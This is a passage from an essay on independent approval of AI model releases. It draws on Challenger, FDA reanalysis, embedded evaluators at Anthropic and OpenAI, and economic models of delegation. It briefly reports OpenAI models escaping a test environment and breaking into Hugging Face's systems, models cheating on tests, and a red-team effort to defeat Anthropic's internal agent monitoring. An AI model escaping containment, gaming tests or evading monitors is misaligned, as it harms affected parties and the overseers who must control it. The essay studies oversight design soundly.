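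The managers at Marshall disputed this. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. When they asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, though he knew the cold was taking them "away from goodness". George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, which might ground the shuttle until April.

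Thiokol's staff then asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch, Boisjoly with photographs and Thompson with a sketch of the joint, until they saw they were getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then made the decision without the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Lund later testified that he and his colleagues had found themselves trying to prove the booster would fail, when normally they had to prove it was ready. The Columbia board criticised the same reversal 17 years later.

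Almost none of this reached the people at the top. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, had rejected his deputy's suggestion to alert Aldrich. At about 11.30 that night Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to tell him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy thought that issue belonged to his own level of management and had been resolved there. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all told the Rogers Commission that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. Moore and Aldrich also hadn't known that O-ring damage had led to a formal constraint on launches in 1985, or that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. The commission found that there was no safety representative on the earlier call with Thiokol because nobody had thought to invite one.

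The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched Challenger if they had known all the facts. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the commission learned about the call from McDonald.

This account fits Jensen and Meckling's theory fairly well. Boisjoly had inspected the blackened joints himself, and the managers kept asking him to put what he knew into numbers he didn't have. Yet the engineers could have made some of that knowledge general. All four earlier flights with O-rings below 65°F had shown heat damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. A simple chart of every flight, damaged or not, would have shown this pattern to someone who had never seen a booster.

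It is less clear that Challenger supports leaving approval with the builder. Thiokol was the builder, and Hardy's refusal to launch against its advice gave it something close to a veto. Its managers gave up that veto, in the commission's judgement to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy and Reinartz, who kept the dispute from Aldrich, were hardly outsiders either, since they were responsible for the booster project. The case supports approval by the engineers who did the work, but it supports letting approvers hear from those engineers directly about equally well. AI companies can be divided in the same way, because "the builder" may include people who trained a model, people who tested it and managers who promised it to customers.

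### Vaughan's reading

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan doubts that the engineers' judgement had been sound all along. She describes the launch as a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct, and says it came at the end of a gradual decline in judgement in which the engineers had taken part.

Trouble with the O-rings began in the late 1970s. Each time, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains, engineers found the cause and fixed it, for example with a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning safely. NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which a group slowly comes to accept as normal what an outsider would see as a clear departure from its standards. According to a passage from her book quoted in Times Higher Education, both managers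 and engineers believed the joints were acceptable. In the summary of her account in Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, NASA's staff had followed every prescribed procedure.

Some of the commission's evidence supports her. One chart Boisjoly presented that night listed Thiokol's reasons for continuing to fly with damaged seals, and he testified that part of it had been his "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. The booster project had stopped treating O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it sent Aldrich no anomaly reports about it. But at least some engineers were still alarmed. Six months before the accident, Boisjoly wrote a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, warning that the company might lose a flight unless it immediately put a team to work on the joint.

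The two accounts also differ over what the managers knew. Vaughan holds that they had all the information and went ahead anyway. That seems right for Mulloy and his colleagues at Marshall, but not for Aldrich and Moore.

If Vaughan is right, the people who know a system best may be badly placed to notice how far their own standards have moved. Boisjoly would almost certainly have stopped the launch if the decision on 27 January had been his. But if his colleagues had made every launch decision from the start, there might have been much the same series of flights with damaged seals, because they had helped to build the case for flying. An outsider who knew far less about the joint might have asked why hot gas was reaching the seals at all. Similarly, researchers' closeness to the work helps them spot what is new about a model, but after seeing several models in a row cheat occasionally on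 tests, they may stop treating the cheating as a warning.

### Whether a second signature makes people careless

Adding an approver who understands little may do harm, for reasons the political scientist Scott Sagan gave about security guards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more security staff at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding them could backfire. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, explains Sagan's three reasons with examples from other fields.

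A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats both a system and its backup. The DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, but they all ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident that destroyed that part cut them all. Two approvers can fail together in the same way if they rely on the same flawed test report.

Another is shirking, where people take less care over a check if they know that others have done it or will do it later. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because of switches installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the reviewers missed the fault partly because there were so many of them, although the crash alone can't establish that.

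Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, where people take bigger risks because they feel protected. Norman's example is drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. A builder who expects a reviewer to catch mistakes might likewise hand over a less finished system.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults when working alone. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, and only 1% of faults get past both. But if they share the same training and read the same documents, the second may catch only 40% of what the first missed, so 6% of faults get past both.

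| Checking arrangement | First checker misses | Second misses, of what is left | Faults that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful checker | 10% | – | 10% |
| Two independent checkers | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Two checkers with shared blind spots | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Shared blind spots, and the first relaxes | 20% | 60% | 12% |

Shared blind spots make the second check less useful, but missing 6% of faults is still better than missing 10%. Requiring a second signature does harm only if it makes people less careful. If the first checker relaxes and misses 20% of faults, the pair misses 12%, which is worse than one careful checker. The break-even point is a miss rate of about 17% for the first checker. If the second checker were independent, the first would have to stop checking altogether before the pair did as badly as one careful checker. Shirking is therefore most dangerous when the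 second approver relies on the first's view of the system.

Nobody seems to know how strong these effects are in practice. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004), a reply to Sagan, shows how much the best number of guards depends on the assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Two guards then do best, at about 84%, and six are useless. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard. The force then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, a larger force soon comes close to 100%. Bunn pointed out that there were no public data on the true size of the effect.

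People can also be braver in larger groups. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn suggests that a larger force might stand and fight. Similarly, a reviewer who expects support from a second reviewer may be more willing to object to a launch.

Bunn proposed using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage to measure how the number of people involved affects the results. An AI company could test its approvers similarly by planting known faults in a safety file and counting how many each person finds. Some approvers would believe they were the only signer, and others would know that someone else would also sign.

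### Having to answer for a decision

People may relax when someone else is checking, which is the basis of the shirking argument, but they may also take more care if they expect to justify their judgement to that person. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that the effect of accountability depends heavily on the audience and the timing.

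People tend to think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone who is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. It also helps if they don't know which answer that person prefers and expect to be judged on their reasoning rather than the outcome. If they know the preferred answer, they often shift towards it. People who have already committed themselves tend to focus on defending what they did.

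A second signer can therefore make the first more careful, but many sign-offs don't meet these conditions. During the Challenger call, Thiokol's managers knew which answer their customer wanted. At an AI company, a review that starts after the team has finished testing and announced a release date will probably lead the team to improve its defence of the model rather than its testing. Much of the research comes from laboratory experiments with little at stake, so it is more useful for designing a review than for predicting how much the review will achieve.

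Another reply to the shirking argument is to make one named person answerable, however many others check the work. British regulators adopted this approach for banks after the 2008 financial crisis, when it had proved hard to hold senior bankers personally responsible for collective decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, a regulator must approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of the areas they answer for. If the bank breaks the rules in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This is close to the accountable director that the Robens committee wanted, but adds a personal penalty.

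The evidence that the regime changed conduct is weak. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, surveyed firms for an evaluation it published in 2020, and most reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. However, they were answering a regulator with power over them, and the regime covered all UK banks, which left no similar group for comparison.

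One of the few penalties under the regime involved an approver who relied too much on a builder. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform supplied by Sabis, a company in the same banking group, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure the bank obtained enough assurance that Sabis was ready to operate the platform. The regime had been in force for two years by then, but the threat of a personal penalty did not make him question the supplier closely enough. A single case can't show how many other managers the threat made more careful.

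## The case for giving independent approvers technical knowledge of their own

Drug regulators face TSB's problem with every application, because the company seeking approval also ran the trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the decision itself and employs people who can redo the company's analysis. A similar system for AI models would keep approval separate from building and give approvers the technical expertise to check the builders' work. That takes money, time and scarce staff, and it brings approvers closer to the people they are meant to check.

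### Drug regulators and raw data

A company applying to sell a new drug in the United States sends each patient's results to the FDA as well as the averages, and usually the computer programs that produced the main findings. The agency's doctors and statisticians can repeat the analysis, change its assumptions or read the file of a patient who died.

Reviewing individual records sometimes changes the decision. In *The FDA's Critique of the Anturane Reinfarction Trial* (1980), FDA officials Robert Temple and Gordon Pledger explained why the agency had not accepted a gout drug as a treatment for heart attack survivors. The trial seemed to show that the drug cut sudden deaths by about three-quarters in the early months. When FDA reviewers examined the deaths one by one, they found that the investigators had classified causes of death inconsistently, in ways that tended to favour the drug, and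 had decided to exclude some deaths after they occurred. The apparent benefit depended heavily on those choices. A summary table of sudden deaths in each group would not have shown how the investigators decided which deaths were sudden.

Experts can disagree even when they have the raw data. In 2010 the FDA reviewer Thomas Marciniak read patient files from a trial of 4,447 people, which the maker of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone had used to argue that the drug was safe for the heart. He concluded that the handling of cases had favoured the drug. The FDA restricted rosiglitazone that September and had a team at Duke University reclassify the trial's deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Duke's results broadly matched the original ones, and in 2013 the agency lifted most of the restrictions. The patient files made it possible to settle the dispute, though it took three years.

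It is hard to say how often reanalysis changes a study's conclusion. *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (Ebrahim et al., 2014) found 37 published reanalyses, 13 of which reached a different conclusion from the original article. That proportion probably overstates the usual rate, since a reanalysis that changes nothing is harder to publish. Only five of the 37 had no authors in common with the original article.

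Europe offers a rough comparison. The European Medicines Agency long relied more than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on companies' own study reports and summaries, although it could ask for more. In September 2022 it began a pilot, planned to cover about ten applications, in which its assessors could use individual patients' data. Even before the pilot, though, the two agencies usually agreed. Kashoki and colleagues (2020) found that they reached the same decision on over 90% of more than 100 applications that both had decided between 2014 and 2016.

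Raw data may make more difference than this suggests, because most of these companies were applying in both places and knew that FDA statisticians would go through the same trials. The European agency may have been getting some of the benefit of American checking without doing it itself. If so, an approver's ability to rerun an analysis has much of its effect before the application arrives, by making companies more careful, and a count of reversed decisions would not include that effect.

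The FDA passes much of the cost to the companies. In fiscal year 2025 it charged about $4.3 million to review an application with clinical data, and such fees pay for well over half of its work on human drugs. Critics worry that this makes the agency dependent on the industry, but a company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves or refuses the drug, and it can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator. These rules remove two incentives to be lenient, as the Gujarat researchers' central pool did.

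British nuclear regulation has a less expensive version of the idea. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the operator of a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer" for any safety work it buys. The operator can hire a contractor to analyse how a reactor would behave in an earthquake, but it needs staff of its own who know why the analysis is necessary, can specify it, and can review the result before relying on it, even if they couldn't do the whole analysis themselves. TSB lacked this kind of knowledge of its supplier's platform, and NASA had let its own expertise decline when it handed shuttle work to a contractor. The drawback is that an operator must keep paying experts who mostly check other people's work, and in a year without problems, cutting them looks like an easy way to save money.

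### Employee-like access at Anthropic and OpenAI

No outside approver of AI models has anything like the FDA's data, staff or power to refuse. The closest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, who gets access and reviews the model but has no power to refuse it.

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that most outside testers have used an external interface, which lets them question a model but not see how the company uses and monitors it internally. This limitation matters more now that companies use their unreleased models for a large share of their research and programming. An evaluator working inside the company can read logs, try to get past the monitoring, and ask engineers why a test gave an odd result.

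METR made the first attempt in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Working on site evidently doesn't guarantee useful access, since according to Charnock and colleagues the investigators couldn't query the model involved or get at the infrastructure data directly.

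In September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting evaluators continuously, and on 15 October it announced that a METR team had started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details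 of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

These terms are a real change. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published five days later under an older agreement, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or cut any part of the text, though it did neither. Even so, outsiders can trust a favourable review more if the company could not have suppressed an unfavourable one.

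METR's next assessment shows how much redaction can still remove. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team's work was equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. Over eleven weeks from 12 August, they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this post, a much wider right than the October terms describe. The evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table describing which important evidence it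 could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

Charnock and colleagues report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed Anthropic in promising to give independent evaluators employee-like access, though they describe only Anthropic's arrangement as ongoing. They recommend continuous assessment, so that evaluators can track changes in a company's systems and check that fixes keep working.

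Besides METR, Anthropic has brought in SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

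Evaluators need more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) summarizes remarks on the METR arrangement by Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

### Minimum conditions, and a critic

On 18 September, about four weeks before Anthropic announced METR's access, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

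1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company hosts several evaluating organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without going through management. Redaction is time-limited and protects only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
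4. The company can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding doesn't depend on its goodwill.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

Anthropic's October terms come close to meeting the letter's conditions on access and publication. The redactions in METR's November assessment are harder to judge. The letter allows companies to protect intellectual property, which includes secrets that would help a competitor, but a rule that lets a company remove anything non-public goes well beyond that. Accenture may struggle to meet the condition about other business, since helping companies adopt AI is a large part of what it sells.

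In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers "No", for reasons to do with independence, staffing and authority.

On independence, Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it takes tokens, which are units of model use and the main thing these companies sell. Its website says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

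The staffing objection is that METR has about 35 employees, not all of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. The objection about authority is that Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave. Anthropic's chief executive compared the plan to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside large banks. Gyges rejects the comparison, partly because a bank cannot opt out of supervision. However, Gyges considers METR's lack of independence the most serious problem.

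Nine days later, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, published what amounts to a partial reply, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI well enough to "verify" a company's claims about it. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other researchers could then check their reasoning, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring overly friendly investigators. People would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust it to get every difficult judgement right.

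This is a good answer to the worry about friendships, provided the evidence is published. Cotra expected some redactions, but six weeks later Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence for METR's conclusions, so outsiders again had to trust METR's judgement on those points. There is some reason to trust it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but added that its models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Evaluators who only wanted to please their hosts would have had little reason to add that, although one disagreement on a point of degree doesn't prove that their judgement can be trusted.

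Publishing evidence doesn't give evaluators authority. Six people who understand a model very well still can't stop the company from releasing it. Effective challenge also requires standing, and METR's currently comes mainly from what it can say in public. Charnock and colleagues propose more formal routes. A named senior employee would have to answer the evaluators' findings, serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the worst would eventually go to a government agency. A board that heard directly from embedded evaluators and could reverse a launch would be fairly close to an independent, informed approver, though it would still have to understand what the evaluators told it.

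### Testing what an approver understands

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether the person who signs for a system understands it well enough to do so, which organisations usually assume from the person's seniority. The researchers worry that a safety case is becoming weaker evidence that anybody understands the system. Writing a good safety case used to force people to work through the argument, but an AI model can now write a coherent one without anyone having done so.

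Their method, published in August 2026, uses two documents. The "Understanding Basis" is an expanded safety case that explains why the available understanding is enough for a particular decision. It covers whether the argument is consistent, whether evidence supports it, whether it agrees with outside sources, and whether its simplifications are close enough to the truth. The approver then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which they claim to understand this material well enough to make the decision and justify that claim.

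The statement covers four objects of understanding:

- **The safety justification** is the set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe to deploy.
- **The system in context** is the system together with the people, software and surroundings that determine whether it can do harm.
- **The decision in its frame** covers what the decision is for, and what follows if it is wrong.
- **The choice of frame** is the reason for facing this decision and not some alternative.

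The other three depend on the choice of frame. An approver might understand perfectly whether a model with a certain filter is safe to release to everyone, but never have asked why the company isn't releasing it only to vetted partners.

The approver shows five capabilities for each object. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for these capabilities using a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code.

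| Capability | What the approver must be able to do | A test devised for RobotCorp |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace why the main claims follow from the evidence | Rank the features of the system that the case depends on most, and justify the top three |
| Explain | Put the argument in their own words | Explain the system without notes to a colleague, who must then be able to restate its hazards and controls |
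| Predict | Say what happens to the case if something changes | Write down the effect of six changes that an expert has kept hidden, such as halving the overseers' capacity, and get at least five right or well reasoned |
| Challenge | Find weaknesses nobody has pointed out | Find all the errors an expert has planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are |
| Revise | Say how the case would have to change to support the decision | Work out which claims weaken if a key measurement proves unreliable, and the smallest repair that would restore them |

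No approver could do all this for every part of a frontier model's safety case, and the method doesn't require it. For each part, the approver declares either direct grasp or warranted deference. Direct grasp means the approver can personally reconstruct and defend the part. Warranted deference means the approver can't do that, but knows what the part contributes and has stated good reasons to trust the people who produced it. The evaluations team's experience would be a poor reason if that team also wanted the launch.

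The approver keeps a register of what they don't understand. Each entry records how well they understand the item (not at all, only its role, partially or fully) and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If it doesn't, they note the gap and continue. If it does, the gap counts against their claim to understand enough, and they must learn what they're missing, defer to someone else and state why, or decline to decide.

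In the earlier example, a model scored 30% on a laboratory-planning test, and the researcher suspected weak elicitation. Suppose the company's policy calls for extra safeguards if the model's real ability is above 50%. The approver knows that the score supports the claim that no extra safeguards are necessary, but she can't follow how the team prompted and equipped the model, so her grasp is "role only". Her decision depends on those details, because the model could be released as planned if its true ability were 35% but would need extra safeguards if it were 80%.

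She could have her own expert fix the tool errors and rerun the test. Or she could defer to others' judgment and write down why, for example, that evaluators with no stake in the launch repaired the tools, repeated the test with several attempts at each task, and got 36%. If she can do neither before the launch date, the entry is a reason not to sign. The table shows her entry beside two from Barrett and colleagues, a general illustration and one from the RobotCorp exercise.

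| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on grasping it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal mechanism of an evaluation | Role only | No, only its result matters | Record the gap and carry on |
| Claimed performance of RobotCorp's oversight controls | Role only | Yes | Close the gap, defer with a reason or don't decide |
| Elicitation in the laboratory-planning test | Role only | Yes, because the true ability may be above 50% | Rerun the test, defer to an independent repeat or don't sign |

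The example in the top row also shows the method's greatest weakness, which is that an approver can't always tell which gaps matter. "Only its result matters" is safe if the result is sound, but that may depend on the mechanism the approver doesn't understand. If the researcher had kept her suspicion to herself, the approver might well have filled in the entry for the laboratory test the same way. As Jensen and Meckling explained, people often learn that a fact was crucial only after something has gone wrong. An embedded evaluator could probably help by going through the register and challenging every "no".

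There is no evidence yet that the method improves decisions. In the RobotCorp exercise, four team members played the decision-maker, each drafting parts of a statement for one object. They devised tests for each object but neither took them nor tried them on real decision-makers. The tests would also take a lot of senior people's time, since there are ten for the system in context alone. The exercise did prompt some useful honesty from one participant, who was uneasy about how complete the safety argument looked and wrote that a good argument can make people feel they understand something before they really do.

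### AI models as reviewers

Since experts are scarce, an approver might ask another AI model to explain the evidence and look for flaws in it. Evaluators already do some of this. The OpenAI incident produced so much material that METR and Redwood Research used AI agents for much of the analysis, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

Besides reading logs, an approver also needs to know whether a test was worth running and whether its method could support its conclusion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured a related skill, telling a good proposal for AI safety research from a weaker one. They had a Claude model write 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had rated one at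 least two points above the other.

Frontier models picked the same proposal as that researcher between about 41% and 60% of the time, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Flipping a coin for 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so even the top result was barely better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time.

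Every other model scored within the range that guessing would usually produce, including some released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5. So the skill TASTE measures doesn't seem to improve automatically with each release. Only Fable 5 improved consistently when it could reason for longer, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could move a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. An AI reviewer with this tendency might overrate a safety file that neatly answers the builder's own questions, when the approver needs to know whether those were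 the right questions.

TASTE is limited because it has no correct answers, only the preferences of researchers with six months to four years of experience, who before discussion agreed with one another about as often as expected by chance. Choosing between research plans also differs from checking a finished evaluation. But other tests point in a similar direction. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on choices that arise in long engineering and research tasks. The models did worst, averaging 35.9%, on engineering problems where they had to recognise a mistake before the agent doing the work had noticed it.

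An AI reviewer's strictness can also depend heavily on the wording of its prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested Llama 3.3, an older open model, on research proposals. With an ordinary prompt, the model identified only 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. A more aggressive prompt raised this to 55.6%, but the model then also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Whoever writes the prompt therefore has considerable influence over the verdict, and at an AI company that person may work for the builder.

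AI reviewers are probably most useful to an approver for tasks where someone can check their answers, such as rerunning a calculation or finding places where a summary differs from the full report. Barrett and colleagues suggest testing whether an approver notices a flaw in the logic of a plausible AI-written analysis. This test would suit any approver who relies on AI reviewers for more than checkable tasks.

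## How much information is lost when a builder reports to an approver

An approver with her own experts, or with evaluators inside the company, costs much more than one who reads the builder's report and signs. Whether the extra money is well spent depends on how much the cheaper approver fails to learn. The three views first disagree about whether the builder's bias does more damage than the knowledge lost when someone else makes the decision. Economists have studied this trade-off since the early 1980s, and we can use their theories to roughly estimate both effects.

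### The right to decide and real control

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A chief executive may have the formal authority to reject any project. But if she knows little about the projects her managers propose, and their aims aren't too far from hers, her best course is to approve what they suggest. The managers then have real authority over which projects go ahead.

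In their theory, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. She succeeds with probability *E* and he succeeds with probability *e*. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her, and his favourite is worth a fraction *a* of that to her on average. If she finds out, she picks her own favourite. If only he does, she accepts his. Before counting the cost of her effort, her expected gain is:

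*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB*

Suppose *B* is 1, *a* is 0.6, and she finds out 20% of the time while he does 90% of the time. Her expected gain is about 0.63, and most of it comes from his suggestions. If she studied the projects harder and found out 50% of the time, her gain would rise to 0.77, provided he kept working as hard. But Aghion and Tirole expect him to work less, because she would be more likely to overrule him. If he found out less than about 44% of the time, she would be worse off than before.

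This loss of initiative is an argument against some kinds of close checking, but not all. Aghion and Tirole contrast their theory with cases such as embezzlement or tax evasion, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong and closer checking makes people behave better. Approving an AI model involves both kinds of checking. Confirming that the builder ran the tests it promised is like an audit. Discovering an unexpected danger depends on initiative, and the builder's staff may search less hard if they expect someone else to take over the question.

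The superior also loses real authority when she has too many projects to study or too little time. In one version of the theory, she can delay a product to investigate it, but the faster the product becomes obsolete, the sooner she gives up and approves it. Frontier models become obsolete quickly, so their approvers are under this kind of pressure. Aghion and Tirole also find that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's may withhold information that would make her investigation easier, because he expects her to use it to overrule him. He would share it if the decision were his. Taking the decision away from builders can therefore reduce how much they tell the approver.

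### Advice that nobody can check

An approver who can't investigate at all has to rely on what the builder tells her. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased expert's cheap talk can still be informative. The expert in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the ranges become fewer and wider as the two parties' aims diverge.

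Suppose an approver must decide how widely to release a model, on a scale from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everyone). The right point depends on how safe the model is. Only the builder knows that point, and to the approver every point is equally likely. The approver wants the release to be at the right point, while the builder wants it to be wider by an amount *b*. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual release and the one they want.

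Let *b* be 0.1. If the approver believed exact figures, the builder would add 0.1 to every one, so she can't rely on them. But she can believe a report that the right point is "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". She then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the right point is 0.3, the builder wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. The builder prefers 0.15 when the right point is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. A report with three ranges wouldn't work, because the builder would sometimes gain by naming the wrong one.

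If the builder decides, the approver's expected loss is *b*². If the builder sends a report with *N* ranges, her loss is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3, for any whole number *N* such that 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The table gives her loss for four levels of bias.

| Builder's bias (*b*) | Builder decides | Approver decides after the most informative report | Approver decides with no report |
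|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.016 (three ranges) | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 (two ranges) | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 (two ranges) | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 (no useful report) | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.1, the approver's expected loss is three times as large when she decides as when the builder does, even though she uses the builder's report as well as anyone could. Letting the builder decide is better for her until the bias reaches about 0.29, which is also the standard deviation of the right point as she sees it. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, similarly concluded in a more general setting that the person in charge should hand over the decision unless the conflict of aims is large compared with her uncertainty.

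Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the approver worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict is extreme. This matters here because a sign-off is a kind of veto. But *Accept or Reject* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) reports that Anthony Marino showed in a 2007 paper that a veto can be better than delegation even when the bias is small, because it discourages people from proposing poor projects.

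### A release decision with invented numbers

The result changes when the approver can only say yes or no. Suppose a model has a 1%, 10% or 40% chance of being unsafe. The builder knows which it is, and the approver knows only how common each risk level is. Releasing a safe model is worth 1 to society and 1 to the builder. Releasing an unsafe one harms society by 20, but the builder bears only 5 of that harm. Blocking a model is worth 0 to everyone.

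| Chance that the model is unsafe | How often this happens | Value of release to society | Value of release to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 35% | −1.10 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 15% | −7.40 | −1.40 |

Society would want only the 1% models released, but the builder would release the 10% models too. If the builder decides, expected social value is 0.5 × 0.79 − 0.35 × 1.10 = 0.01, so its bias removes almost all of the benefit of releasing the 1% models.

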